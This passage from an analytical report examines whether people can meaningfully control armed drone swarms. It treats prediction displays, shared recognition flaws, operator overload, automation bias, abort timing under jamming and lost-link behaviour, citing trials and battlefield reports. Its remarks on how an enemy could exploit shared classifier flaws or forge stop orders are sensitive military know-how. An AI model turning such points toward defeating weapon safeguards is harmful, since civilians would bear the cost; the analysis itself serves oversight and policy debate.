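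How accurately an operator can predict a swarm's future state depends on the display. Walker, Lewis and Sycara (2016) compared four displays in *The Effect of Display Type on Operator Prediction of Future Swarm States*. One showed every robot, and another showed only the group's average position with an ellipse around it. Participants predicted the swarm's future state equally accurately with these two displays. They did worse with the other two, which showed only a few leader robots.

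This finding could help designers simplify displays for busy operators, but it is less reassuring as evidence of control over force. The participants were predicting the group's pattern, and an ellipse is enough for that because it leaves out the individual robots. An operator who saw only an ellipse over a village might correctly predict that the swarm would reach the market square in a minute, but she couldn't tell which drone was about to dive, or at what.

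A commander also has to predict how the swarm will respond to her own commands. In *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Swarms in the Presence of Latency*, Walker, Nunnally and colleagues (2012) had people steer a simulated swarm to find targets. They found evidence that leaving a swarm alone for a while can help, because it may need time to settle before it gets a new command. They called this "neglect benevolence". The same command can have different effects depending on when the operator gives it. Delays in the communication link made participants worse at the task, but a display that predicted the swarm's movements helped to remove this effect.

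*Improving Operator Recognition and Prediction of Emergent Swarm Behaviors* (Walker, 2017), a dissertation based on four user studies, concludes that the way a display summarises the swarm significantly affects how well people can work with it. The interface should therefore count as part of the weapon when judging whether an operator can predict what the swarm will do. An operator trained on one display may predict poorly with another, even if the drones are identical.

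It is hard to say how well these findings apply to soldiers. *Designing Effective Human-Swarm Interaction Interfaces* (2025) tested 31 people, mostly students, who used a tablet to guide a swarm around hazards. The researchers interrupted each five-minute task twice to ask 14 questions about what was happening. In *Trust Aware Emergency Response for A Resilient Human-Swarm Cooperative System* (2020), 50 online workers earned two dollars each to watch videos of a swarm and judge whether something had gone wrong. These are reasonable ways to study perception, but the participants weren't under fire and no enemy was trying to mislead them.

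### When every drone makes the same mistake

How often a swarm goes wrong matters, and so does whether its drones go wrong separately or together.

Suppose each of the twelve engagements has a 2% chance of hitting a target the operator never meant to permit, such as a tractor. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong attack during the mission is 1 − 0.98¹², or about 21.5%.

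Now suppose that the drones all have the same flaw, which shows up only in certain conditions. For example, their recognition software might mistake tractors for tanks when there is fresh snow, which there is on 2% of missions. The drones make only mistakes on those missions and none on the rest.

| | Independent errors | One shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one wrong attack | 21.5% | 2% |
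| Chance of three or more | 0.15% | 2% |
| Chance that all twelve are wrong | practically zero | 2% |
| Average number of wrong attacks per mission | 0.24 | 0.24 |

Both swarms would average twelve wrong attacks over fifty missions. The swarm with independent errors would typically spread them over ten or eleven missions, while the swarm with the shared flaw would make all twelve on one snowy morning, possibly after months without a wrong attack.

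A commander who looks only at the top row would choose the shared flaw, and one who looks only at the bottom row would have no preference. Neither row shows the worst case. To foresee it, she would need to know how the errors are distributed as well as how common they are, and she can't learn that from a single accuracy figure in a manual.

Shared flaws are a realistic risk. In the first Golden Horde test, one faulty software load sent both bombs to the wrong place. The seven V2Us that reportedly dived at a Ukrainian village market may be another case, if software chose the market. Good engineering practice makes shared flaws more likely. Phillips and colleagues load identical software onto every drone so that each one flies with the software they tested. This is clearly sensible for collision avoidance, but in an armed swarm it would put any flaw in the recognition software on every drone.

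An enemy can also look for a shared flaw. The snow in the example falls on 2% of missions by chance. If the enemy discovers that these drones classify a certain arrangement of tarpaulins on a farm trailer as a tank, it could trigger the flaw on every mission.

Testing also becomes harder. If all 300 encounters in a trial take place on one dry afternoon, they test the swarm in only one set of weather conditions.

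### Voting doesn't help much

Requiring several drones to agree before any of them attacks is an obvious defence, but it protects less when the drones make the same errors. In the earlier voting example, the three-out-of-five rule cut wrongful attacks from 5% to 0.12% only because the drones erred independently. If their errors are fully shared, all five misread the vehicle together and the figure returns to 5%, even if the rule requires all five to agree.

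In practice, some errors are likely to be shared and others independent. Suppose each drone still misreads 5% of civilian vehicles, but one percentage point of this comes from a flaw common to all of them. Under the three-drone rule, the swarm then attacks about 1.06% of civilian vehicles, roughly nine times as many as if all errors were independent. Requiring unanimity lowers this only to 1%, and adding more drones with the same flaw cannot lower it further.

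To get below that floor, the designer has to make the drones differ. One might carry a thermal camera and another a radar, or two companies might train separate recognition programs on separate images. This costs money and gives up some of the simplicity that makes swarms cheap. It may also only partly help, since a tracked excavator is hot, metallic and tracked, like a tank, whichever sensor a drone carries.

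### Is a known error rate enough?

Defenders of swarm-level control can reply that commanders have never known exactly what their weapons will do. Nobody can predict where each fragment of a shell will land. If knowing how the fragments spread is enough for soldiers to act responsibly, knowing a swarm's error rate should also be enough.

*Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Devitt, 2021) illustrates meaningful control with two archers. An expert senses the wind, waits for a lull and shoots. A gust may still carry her arrow off course, but Devitt regards her as having meaningful control because she used her skill and judged the conditions. A novice who shoots rashly doesn't have it, even if he wants to hit the bullseye just as much. On this view, control requires competence and justified expectations, but not certainty about the result.

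That seems right, and it means a commander need not know every target in advance. But a swarm's error rate is a weaker basis for expectations than the spread of an archer's arrows.

A drone's classification errors fall in different places from the misses of an arrow or a shell. An arrow or a shell that misses usually lands somewhere near the point its user aimed at, so she can protect people by keeping that point well away from them. A drone that misclassifies goes to whatever resembles its target. In the operator's box, an excavator two kilometres from the nearest tank could be in more danger than a cottage a hundred metres from it. To protect people, the operator would have to know about everything in six square kilometres that the software might classify as a tank, which is an unreasonable demand.

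The archer can also feel the wind and knows that it affects her arrow, so she knows when not to trust her usual accuracy. Holland Michel (2020), in *The Black Box, Unlocked*, a UNIDIR study of military AI, treats predictability and understandability as separate requirements. A system should do what people expect, and it should do so for reasons they can understand. An error rate measures only predictability. The operator of the swarm with the snow problem could have an accurate figure of 2% and still launch in snow, because nobody had told her that snow affected the software's accuracy. If she had understood what the software relied on, she could have decided not to launch.

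*AI, the Box, and the Black*, a June 2026 article from the Lieber Institute, raises the related legal question of whether an AI process can count as discriminating if nobody can explain its outcome. Someone who accepts statistics alone could answer that it can if it hits the right things often enough, but that answer depends on the next mission resembling the ones that produced the statistics.

A good record may also be partly luck. Devitt distinguishes a soldier who correctly identifies a civilian on good evidence from one who is right by accident. If a swarm has destroyed forty tanks without a mistake, but only in areas with no tractors, its record doesn't show that it can tell a tank from a tractor.

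Statistical predictability can therefore be enough in some places. Over open sea, or in a desert searched beforehand, so few things may resemble the target that even a flaw shared by all the drones would do limited harm. In a suburb, the commander would need error rates from similar suburbs, some knowledge of what causes the errors, and a reason to think they won't all happen at once. No published trial of an armed swarm described so far provides these.

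She can still limit the harm from errors she cannot foresee by sending the drones in waves. Suppose she sends the twelve in four waves of three, and somebody checks what each wave has hit before the next one leaves. If it has snowed, the first three drones hit three tractors and the other nine stay on the ground. Over fifty missions, the shared flaw then causes three wrong attacks on average instead of twelve. Waves help much less with independent errors, because one drone's mistake is little evidence that the next drone will make one. They also give the surviving tanks time to scatter, and they work only if the person checking can tell a burnt-out tractor from a burnt-out tank.

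## How closely can one operator judge each target?

An operator who can't foresee which vehicles her swarm will find could still judge each one after a drone finds it. She may do this well if the candidates arrive minutes apart and she gets a clear view of each. If all twelve drones ask for approval in the same minute, she can do little more than check that each picture looks like a tank. One study found that one person can supervise about a hundred robots with only occasional overload, but its participants never had to judge a real target.

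### More than recognising a tank

Identifying a target is sometimes easier than deciding whether and how to attack it. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023) retells an example from Afghanistan in which Taliban fighters are shooting at American soldiers from the roof of a small apartment building. The soldiers know who their enemies are, but not whether there are families inside. Perfect recognition software wouldn't help them choose whether to destroy the building with artillery or an air strike, go in and aim at the fighters, or withdraw.

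The hypothetical operator has to answer similar questions about every armoured vehicle in her box. She can at least partly answer some of them before launch.

| Question | What she can settle before launch | What may change during the mission |
|---|---|---|
| Is it the right type of object? | Which types the drones may attack | Mud or snow may confuse the software, or a friendly tank may drive in |
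| Is it still a lawful target? | Whether the enemy is fighting with such vehicles in the area | The enemy may start using a troop carrier as an ambulance |
| Who is nearby? | Where people live, and where the hospitals and schools are | Civilians may arrive, leave or take shelter |
| Is anyone surrendering or wounded? | Almost nothing | Soldiers may raise their hands or collapse at any moment |
| Is the expected harm excessive? | Roughly what a tank is worth, and how much harm would be acceptable | The tank's importance and the number of people at risk |

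Surrender is the hardest of these to plan for. If a crew climbs out and stands beside its tank with raised hands, a target profile built on the turret, tracks and engine heat still matches the tank.

Proportionality is harder to judge in an attack with many weapons, because the value of one strike depends on the results of the others. Suppose the commander decides that destroying a tank would justify serious damage to one inhabited house. If the enemy turns back after losing eight tanks, the ninth strike gains much less than the first, and the same damage may now be excessive. An operator who approves twelve strikes separately could also lose track of the total damage. Each strike might seem acceptable by itself, but together they could wreck twelve houses. Judging targets one at a time is therefore not always more careful than judging the attack as a whole.

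### Twelve requests in one minute

If all twelve drones find a candidate target within the same minute and each strike needs the operator's approval, she has five seconds per target to open the drone's picture, recognise the vehicle, check for people nearby and decide.

A careful look at each drone's picture might take thirty seconds. She would need six minutes for all twelve, and she would not open the last one until five and a half minutes had passed. Tanks driving at 30 km/h cover three kilometres, the length of her box, in six minutes.

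The requests will probably come in bunches, because tanks often travel together and the drones all start searching at the same time. The operator therefore can't count on the 200 seconds she would have for each candidate if twelve were spread evenly over forty minutes. Rejecting a candidate can also add to the queue, because the drone flies off and finds another, so the quickest way to clear the queue is to approve everything.

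An operator could approve targets in batches, which saves time on pressing buttons but not on looking. If she gets a minute for a screen showing twelve vehicles, she still has only five seconds for each. Batches make more sense when one check covers several targets. Four tanks in a column on an empty road have the same surroundings, so she needs to look for civilians only once. If the tanks are in different villages, she has to check around each one, and putting them on one screen mostly makes it easier to miss the one beside a school. She also needs to be able to remove that tank from the batch without rejecting the other three.

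Pictures in a batch can also go out of date. If the software waits until it has collected six candidate targets, the picture of the first may be several minutes old when the operator approves that target.

Approving a class of target within an area removes the queue. She could spend an afternoon studying maps and aerial photographs before she approves "armoured vehicles in this box for forty minutes". That may well be a better-informed decision than twelve made by glancing at a screen. But she would make it without information about any particular vehicle, so she couldn't answer the questions in the right-hand column of the table.

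The confidence level that commanders accept for target recommendations can matter more than the time an operator spends on each approval. Early reports about Lavender, a program that Israel has used in Gaza to recommend targets, described operators with only seconds to decide on a strike. In a footnote to *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) say those reports were probably wrong, and that Israel's use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels its commanders had accepted. If they are right, whoever set those levels had more influence over who was attacked than the people who approved the targets.

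### One commander and a hundred robots

The best evidence on how much one person can handle comes from the last field exercise of OFFSET, the Pentagon's research programme with unarmed swarms. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) concludes that one person can.

The exercise took place in November 2021 in a mock town at Fort Campbell, a US Army base. The commander wore a virtual-reality headset that showed a model of the town, and gave orders, such as to survey a building. Software usually chose which robots carried out each order. On the main days the swarm had between 81 and 93 real drones and ground robots, plus at least 30 simulated ones.

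Sensors recorded the commander's heart rate, breathing, posture and voice, and the noise in the room. Every five seconds, a program combined these readings into a workload estimate from 0 to 100, with 60 or more counted as overload. Over twelve shifts, 377 of the 12,181 usable estimates (about 3.1%) were in the overload range. None were low enough to count as underload. The longest unbroken overload lasted four minutes and fifteen seconds, on a windy day when the communications network kept failing.

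An overload rate of 3.1% is still a concern, because in a forty-minute mission it comes to about 74 seconds, longer than the minute the operator has to judge all twelve candidates. Overload also tends to happen when the operator is busiest. On the day important visitors were watching, the commander tried to move every robot at once, and 16% of the estimates in the first 35 minutes were in the overload range.

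The figure also has technical weaknesses. Only two people served as commander, and both had helped develop the system and used its interface for several hours a week. The researchers couldn't fit an eye tracker under the headset, so they took the visual part of the workload from a model of one person supervising one aircraft. This matters here because inspecting pictures of possible targets is visual work.

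The study is hard to apply to armed swarms mainly because nobody had to judge a target. Printed tags, which the robots could read a bit like barcodes, stood in for hostile fighters and non-combatants. The software looked up each tag in a table and put the matching icon on the commander's map. No tag was ambiguous in the way a man with a long tool over his shoulder is. The study also didn't test what happens if a commander has to approve each attack.

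Adams and colleagues acknowledge that software would make more mistakes if it had to recognise real objects, and that this could increase the workload. Live video could also increase it. Teams had tried video in earlier exercises and found it of little use outdoors, because the images were poor, bandwidth was short and the robots often lost contact. An operator who has to approve each vehicle by looking at it would depend on this kind of video.

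The workload probably stayed manageable because the commanders left so much to the software. One of them felt "red lined" when he couldn't rely on it to assign robots and had to pick them himself. Approving every target would bring back some of that detailed work. The study therefore supports the claim that one person can direct a large swarm, but it provides little evidence that she can also look closely at what the swarm attacks.

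The description "one person" needs some qualification, because other people swapped batteries, watched for safety hazards and ran the software that passed on the commander's orders. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes an OFFSET team that divided the human work into five roles. Its commander plans the mission but "does not directly command the swarm".

A more recent experiment suggests that a swarm is harder to follow when its size changes suddenly. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, showed 34 people seven-second clips of between 4 and 24 simulated drones. One drone vanished in each clip, and the viewers had to name its colour. They did worse when the number of drones had jumped by eight or more since the previous clip. When the number fell by only two, their accuracy hardly changed, but they tended to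 report at least as much workload as when it stayed the same. An operator who loses a couple of drones may therefore feel no immediate relief. The task involved no targets, though, and Hunt and colleagues point out that software could do most of this monitoring.

### Trusting the software too much or too little

An operator with five seconds to judge a target will rely heavily on the software's label. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its accuracy or the importance of the task warrants. It leads to two kinds of error. The operator may act on bad advice, for example by approving a strike on a tractor that the software has labeled a tank. She may also fail to act because the software raised no alarm, for example by not looking for people near a real tank.

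More accurate software can make the bias worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more of these errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. If the software mislabels one candidate in 200 and the operator sees twelve per mission, she will meet a wrong one about once every 17 missions. By then she will have approved around 200 correct ones and may be checking less carefully.

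Soldiers may resist this better than civilians. In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave a target-identification task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. The cadets identified each target, received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers compared them with 702 members of the public in nine countries, of similar age and education, who had done the same task for Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023). The cadets' trust in the algorithm more closely matched how reliable the algorithm was.

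This is encouraging, and Kahn and colleagues suggest that the cadets' training is the reason, though they say they can't prove it. The cadets were also volunteers, 45% of those invited, and they were answering a survey rather than directing an attack. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now". The task also tested only the first question in the table, what the object is, and not whether the cadets would have noticed a family behind the vehicle.

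A short course for operators might not be enough either. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a study from a Georgetown University research centre, reports that people with only a little experience of a technology can become overconfident in it. Experts can make mistakes too. In 2016, Tesla's then president tested the company's Autopilot and admitted he had missed his exits because he was busy with emails and calls.

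Operators can also make the opposite mistake and reject a machine's correct judgement. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, overrode it with their own wrong judgement. Requiring human approval for each target would not have saved the passengers, because the crew made the mistake.

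Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* concludes that the main risks of military AI come more from how people use it, and sometimes over-rely on it, than from the technology itself. This conclusion puts too much responsibility on the user. An operator who gets twelve requests in a minute has to rely on the software, however well trained she is, because of how other people designed the swarm and planned the mission.

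### What happened in air defence

Armed forces have had this problem with air-defence systems for decades. Designers began adding autonomous functions to these systems in the 1960s because they feared that people would react too slowly to low-flying anti-ship missiles. *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI* (Bode, 2025) describes how the operators gradually turned from active controllers into passive supervisors. They have little to do for long stretches, and then often have only a couple of seconds to decide whether to fire.

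CSET illustrates how an organisation's rules and habits can affect automation bias, regardless of who is at the console. It compares the US Navy's management of Aegis with the US Army's management of Patriot, where operators have less freedom.

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 and killed three airmen. In both cases the system had classified a friendly aircraft as an incoming missile. People were supervising the Patriots, so by the usual labels a human was in or on the loop. But the supervisors had to work from the system's own picture of the sky, which was wrong. Aegis's more flexible design doesn't guarantee a good decision either, as the Vincennes case shows.

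Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, catalogued 28 air-defence systems and looked closely at four that had brought down civilian airliners or friendly aircraft. They argue that human control over particular targeting decisions has become "meaningless" because the systems are too fast and complex for operators to deliberate. They also argue that over decades of use, governments have grown used to a few seconds of supervision without ever openly agreeing that it was enough, and that this unspoken norm may now undercut the negotiations over autonomous weapons.

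Bode and Watts set three conditions for real control over a targeting decision. The operator must understand how the system makes decisions, including its known weaknesses; she must understand the situation; and she must be able to scrutinise the system's choice instead of simply trusting it. She should also be able to call off the attack. An operator with five seconds per vehicle might meet the first condition if she was well trained, but she would struggle with the other two.

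Their evidence is stronger for the claim that nominal control can fail than for any estimate of how often it does. They chose the four systems because something had gone badly wrong, so they were likely to miss cases where operators stopped a mistaken launch. An unspoken norm is also hard to prove. Governments may have accepted hurried decisions only because the alternative was to let a missile hit the ship, without thinking such decisions acceptable elsewhere.

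A ship's crew can't slow down an incoming missile. The hypothetical operator's side, however, chose how many drones to launch and could have programmed them to circle until she was ready, so her five seconds are mostly a design choice. If armed forces cite air defence to justify approving an attacking swarm's targets in a few seconds, that justification often won't apply.

### Fewer drones or earlier decisions

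One possible conclusion is that if it matters that a person judges each target, each operator should have fewer targets to judge. At thirty seconds per candidate, one operator can handle two a minute, so handling twelve simultaneous requests within a minute would take six operators. It would be hard to turn this into a rule setting a maximum number of drones per operator. Hunt and colleagues note that the number of robots one person can supervise varies so widely with the task, the interface and the swarm's behaviour that a universal limit is impractical.

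A limit on requests per minute would be more sensible. The drones could circle until their turn came, as drones in Ukraine's Pasika system do. Some tanks would get away, and some drones would run out of battery.

Armed forces will dislike a rule that requires six operators for twelve drones, because they want automation to save people as well as time. Kahn and colleagues report that an American unit using the Maven Smart System, which helps to identify targets, needed only twenty people to perform about as well as an Iraq war targeting cell with more than 2,000 support staff.

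The alternative is to move human judgement to the planning stage. Van Diggelen and colleagues note that people who decide in advance can deliberate properly but know less about the situation, while people who decide on the spot know more but may have no time to think. They recommend making as many of the moral decisions as possible beforehand and leaving last-minute adjustments to real-time control. They also warn against designs that give a person an impossible task, such as making a decision with too little time or information.

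In their version of this idea, a machine may carry out a moral decision that people have already made, but it may not do anything on its own that affects the decision's outcome. The swarm in the earlier example, which lost drone A and so sent drone B to the vehicle beside the farmhouse, would fail this test unless the commander had considered both possible strikes and would have accepted either.

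So approving a class of target in advance can replace individual judgement if the commander would accept a strike on anything in the box that matches the profile, at any time during the forty minutes. She might reasonably accept this over open sea, but in a suburb she would be accepting strikes beside houses she has never seen, with an unknown number of people inside.

Bode and Watts argue that control at the moment of use is decisive, and that control at earlier stages can't replace it. But the earlier stage they have in mind is research and development. A commander who studies an area an hour before launch knows far more about the attack than an engineer who wrote the software five years ago, so their objection applies less strongly to the control she exercises before launch.

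Designers could combine the two approaches by having the drones attack clear cases and refer only doubtful ones to the operator. If three of the twelve vehicles have people or unidentified objects nearby, she has twenty seconds for each instead of five. This would be an improvement, but the software would decide which cases are doubtful. Longo (2026), in *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, a report on drone swarms in disaster response, warns that what operators see has already been filtered, scored and prioritised. If a drone's camera misses the family behind the tank, the software treats the tank as a clear case, and the operator never sees the picture.

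## Can a person stop a swarm that is jammed or out of contact?

An operator who can't look closely at each target may still prevent some mistakes by stopping an attack already under way. She can often do this if the link works and the drone is far enough from its target. A drone that no longer receives her orders follows its lost-link behaviour, which somebody chose before launch. Her control over a jammed swarm therefore comes almost entirely from decisions made in advance.

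### Four kinds of stop

An abort breaks off an attack but leaves the drone in the air with its warhead. A recall brings the drone back. Retasking gives it another target, area or job. Disabling it, for instance by switching off its motors, leaves it unable to attack.

The effect of an abort depends on what the order applies to. Suppose the operator aborts a drone's attack on a tractor. If the order covers only that drone, the allocation software may treat the tractor as an unassigned target and send the next-nearest drone. To prevent this, the order has to cover the tractor itself, and every drone has to store it as off limits. That is difficult if the tractor is moving, because a drone approaching from the other side has to recognise it as the same vehicle.

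Disabling a drone avoids this problem but can cause a crash. *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction* (Walker, Nunnally and colleagues, 2012) simulated robots whose stop command switched off their motors. That was harmless for wheeled robots, but a quadcopter over a market would fall into the crowd with its explosives. A recall also carries some risk, since a damaged drone might come down among its own side's soldiers.

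### The path of a stop order

In the hypothetical mission, families on tractors drive into the box in the twenty-fifth minute. Five things have to happen before they are safe:

1. The operator notices the tractors.
2. She decides to stop the attack.
3. She sends the order, and at least one drone receives it.
4. The drones pass it on to one another.
5. Each drone accepts the order as genuine and breaks off in time.

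Her picture of the tractors may be out of date when she sees it. Verbruggen notes that live updates from every drone in a large swarm need a lot of bandwidth, while reports that go through a leader drone take longer. Messages can also arrive with different delays, so her map might show one drone where it is now and another where it was ten seconds ago.

An operator's superiors can affect how quickly she decides to abort. Longo argues that meaningful control depends partly on how organisations appraise operators' decisions. If her commander complains about every tank that escapes, she will probably wait for a clearer picture before aborting, and she may not have time.

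How quickly a swarm responds to an order depends on its design. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli expect a swarm that takes orders as a group to respond faster than one whose controllers translate each order for every drone. They also associate the more sophisticated designs with less human influence during the mission. For a plain order to stop, speed probably matters more than that influence, because each drone can obey without working out a new plan with the others.

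If the network splits, the order to stop may reach only some of the drones. Say three of the twelve are behind a ridge, out of contact with both the operator and the other nine. The nine receive her order and stop. The three receive no signal from the nine, so their software may treat the nine as lost and take over the nine's targets, as designers of resilient swarms intend. The three drones she can't reach would then carry out the attacks she tried to stop. She may not realise this, because a drone that has stopped but can't transmit looks the same on her screen as one that never got the order.

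An enemy could also forge a stop order. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli list spoofing and hijacking alongside jamming as risks in hostile environments. A designer can make the drones reject any order without a valid cryptographic code, but the drones will then also reject a genuine order that interference has garbled. It might be sensible to require less proof of authenticity for a stop order than for an attack order, because a forged stop order ruins a mission while a forged attack order could kill people. Armed forces may well refuse, since an enemy who learned to forge stop orders could halt every swarm they sent.

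Verbruggen reports that some researchers think a swarm might be difficult to abort once it starts acting dangerously. This is plausible if the operator can steer only by indirect means, such as virtual signals that the drones weigh against everything else they respond to, but less so if each drone is programmed to obey a direct stop order.

### Twenty seconds

An operator may have only seconds to stop a drone. In an invented case, a drone commits to its target from 400 metres away and flies at 20 metres per second, about the speed Tom's Hardware reports for a Swedish test flight. It will hit in 20 seconds. The operator needs 6 seconds to see that the target is a tractor and 5 to decide, and her order takes 4 to reach the drone. The total is 15 seconds, so the drone breaks off with 5 seconds, or 100 metres, to spare.

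Suppose two drones commit to two tractors at the same moment, and she handles them one after the other. She saves the first tractor after 15 seconds, but her order for the second would arrive after 30 seconds, ten seconds too late. Even if she turned to the second tractor as soon as she had sent her first order, she would finish after 26 seconds, six seconds too late.

Each abort takes 15 seconds, and a drone flies 300 metres in that time. To abort two simultaneous attacks one after the other, she would need the drones to commit at least 600 metres from their targets. To abort all twelve, she would need them to commit from 3.6 kilometres away, which is about the diagonal of her box.

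Here, controlling the swarm as a whole works much better than controlling each drone. A single order to stop everything takes 15 seconds whether two drones are diving or twelve, and she needs to notice only one of the tractors to save both. But she also calls off ten attacks that may have been perfectly good.

The designer could also make the drones commit at least 15 seconds apart. The operator would then have time to abort each attack separately, but the twelve strikes would take about three minutes. In that time, the enemy could scatter or shoot at the drones one by one.

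These figures assume a good link. In one part of the experiment by Walker and colleagues, messages took 10 seconds to travel in each direction. With that delay, the operator's order would arrive at least 20 seconds after the dive began, which is too late even if she decided instantly. The operator of Ukraine's Swarmer system can transmit to the drones only once a minute. With that link, the operator in the example would be ready to send after 11 seconds and would have to send within 16. The chance that her next transmission falls within those five seconds is 5 in 60, or about 8%.

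### A correct order at the wrong moment

An order can do harm if it comes at the wrong time, even if it is correct and every drone receives it. This is because of neglect benevolence, the benefit of leaving a swarm alone while it settles. *Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming* (2018) also discusses neglect tolerance, a measure of how a robot's performance declines while its operator ignores it. An operator trained to worry about that decline may send a swarm too many orders.

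The simulation by Walker and colleagues shows how this happens. Twenty-one people each steered 40 robots around a 100-by-100-metre field to find hidden targets. When a participant ordered a new heading, every robot misjudged it somewhat. The robots then corrected these errors by averaging their headings with their neighbours' every two seconds. Each new order brought the errors back, and swarms that received frequent orders tended to break into separate groups.

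Delay partly protected the participants from this mistake. With the ten-second delay, they gave about 18 orders per mission instead of 28, because they waited to see what each order did. Their swarms held together better but found fewer of the 40 targets, about 17 instead of 20.

*Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms* (Nagavalli, Luo and colleagues, 2014) proved that the effect also exists in a class of simple mathematical models, and gave a way to calculate the best moment for an order. *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction* (Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues, 2015) found that people learned to wait and came close to the best timing, and that displays could help by showing the swarm's progress towards agreement.

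In an armed swarm, neglect benevolence should affect recalls and retasking more than aborts. In Verbruggen's example, a partly fragmented swarm breaks up further when its operator keeps ordering it to join together. If the operator recalls her drones while they are still regrouping, some may drift out of contact and miss later orders. But the drones don't have to agree on anything to stop attacking, so she should abort first, let the swarm settle, and then recall it.

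Verbruggen suggests that swarms may be unsuitable for tasks with time-critical decisions, which would rule out many military uses. That seems too broad for swarms that accept a simple abort command, but it is a fair warning about any swarm whose operator can prevent an attack only by moving the whole group.

### Why drones carry on without their pilots

Jamming has been the main reason Ukraine and Russia have put targeting software on their drones. In 2024 a Ukrainian official told reporters that most units with first-person-view drones, which a pilot steers through a live camera, hit only 30% to 50% of their targets, and that the rate for new pilots could be as low as 10%. The official mainly blamed jamming, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Ukraine’s AI drones are now actively deployed in combat*. The Institute for the Study of War says both countries had increased their focus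 on machine vision by mid-2023. With this software, a drone can keep homing in on a target after losing its pilot's signal.

The report that a drone finished a strike without its operator in November 2025 is less certain than it sounds. In Reuters' *Ukrainian drone pilots look to AI for battlefield edge* (2025), a Ukrainian pilot with the call sign Mex described hitting what appeared to be a Russian tank from 20 kilometres away and said he could not have done it without AI guidance. The claim that the drone had lost its link comes from Amy McAuliffe in Salon, who is apparently describing the same strike. The Reuters story says only that such drones can fly on after losing contact, not that this one did, and it calls the strike "recent" without giving a date.

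McAuliffe's version is plausible because jammers are common on the front line, and she may have had another source. In both versions, a person chose the tank as the target.

There is other evidence that drones finish attacks this way. Russian forces intercepted a Ukrainian drone's video feed, which shows the drone locking onto a target and continuing after it loses its signal, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage*. According to 24tv.ua, an analyst in a Ukrainian drone regiment said in August 2026 the use of such drones was growing.

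The pilot gives up more control if the software takes over earlier. McAuliffe describes a Ukrainian module that guides a drone over the last 500 metres. At the speed in the invented case, a pilot whose link is jammed can't call off the attack for the last 25 seconds. Mex says his system can adjust to a car when he marks a point two or three kilometres away. At the same speed, that period would be 100 to 150 seconds.

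Mex's description also suggests that his software helps choose the target. It has a memory bank of cars, motorcycles and other objects. If a mark is imprecise, the software apparently moves it onto something it recognises, which could be the wrong car on a busy road.

Jamming also creates pressure to automate earlier stages of an attack. A drone that loses contact 500 metres from a tank needs software only to steer, but one that loses contact 20 kilometres away may also need software to find the tank. Some V2U drones from late 2025 had no external link, so nobody could have aborted their attacks.

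### What a drone does when the link fails

Designers have at least six options for what a drone does when it loses contact. They can combine these, for example by having the drone loiter for two minutes and then return.

| Lost-link behaviour | Military cost | Main danger to people |
|---|---|---|
| Return | The attack fails, and the enemy may follow the drone to its base | An armed drone may crash on the way |
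| Land | The enemy may capture the drone | Explosives lie in an unplanned place |
| Loiter | The drone uses up its battery and may lose the target | It may come down anywhere once the battery is empty |
| Disarm | The drone may be useless even if contact returns | The disarming may fail, or the drone may fall on somebody |
| Continue to a target that a person has chosen | Small | The scene may change, and nobody can abort |
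| Continue searching | Smallest | The drone may attack something that no person has seen |

A drone can return only if it can determine its position, and interference may block its satellite navigation as well as its link to the operator. IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine’s Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming* describes a KrattWorks drone that finds its position by comparing the view below with stored satellite images. The manufacturer says the drone can "somewhat" decide whether to return home or fly on until it regains satellite navigation.

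Letting software choose what a drone does after losing contact makes sense if the drone would otherwise be lost. But the operator of an armed swarm needs to know which option the software will pick. If she doesn't know whether her out-of-contact drones are coming home or flying farther into their assigned area, she can't tell her own troops, or anyone else, which areas to avoid.

An enemy can also trigger lost-link behaviour on purpose. If jammed drones land, enemy soldiers can collect them. If they return, one jammer may protect a whole column of tanks. If they keep searching, jamming doesn't protect the tanks, but it means the operator can't call off an attack on a tractor.

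### Should permission to attack expire?

The central choice is whether a drone's permission to attack expires when it loses contact or persists until the mission ends.

If permission expires, each drone may attack only while it keeps receiving a signal from the operator. Trains have a similar safeguard, in which the brakes come on if the driver stops pressing a handle or pedal. No stop order has to arrive, so the three drones behind the ridge would stop once they lost the operator's signal. But expiry doesn't help if the link works perfectly and the operator fails to notice the tractors.

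If drones lose permission to attack when they lose contact, the enemy can defeat the swarm without shooting at it. If a jammer cuts off eight of the twelve drones, only four can still attack. The tanks that escape may go on to kill soldiers whom the swarm was supposed to protect, so commanders have a serious reason to want drones to keep their permission to attack after losing contact.

If a drone's permission to attack remains in force after it loses contact, the humanitarian risk depends on how long it has been out of contact and how much it still has to decide. A drone ten seconds from a tank that the operator has just examined has little left to decide, but one with thirty minutes of searching ahead may choose a target, judge its surroundings and attack on an outdated order.

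A reasonable compromise would let a swarm that loses contact attack a target that a person has already chosen, but not any new one. Ukrainian drones that lock onto a pilot's target already work roughly like this. No one could call off the attack if a bus stopped beside a targeted tank after the link broke, but this danger usually lasts for seconds or a few minutes.

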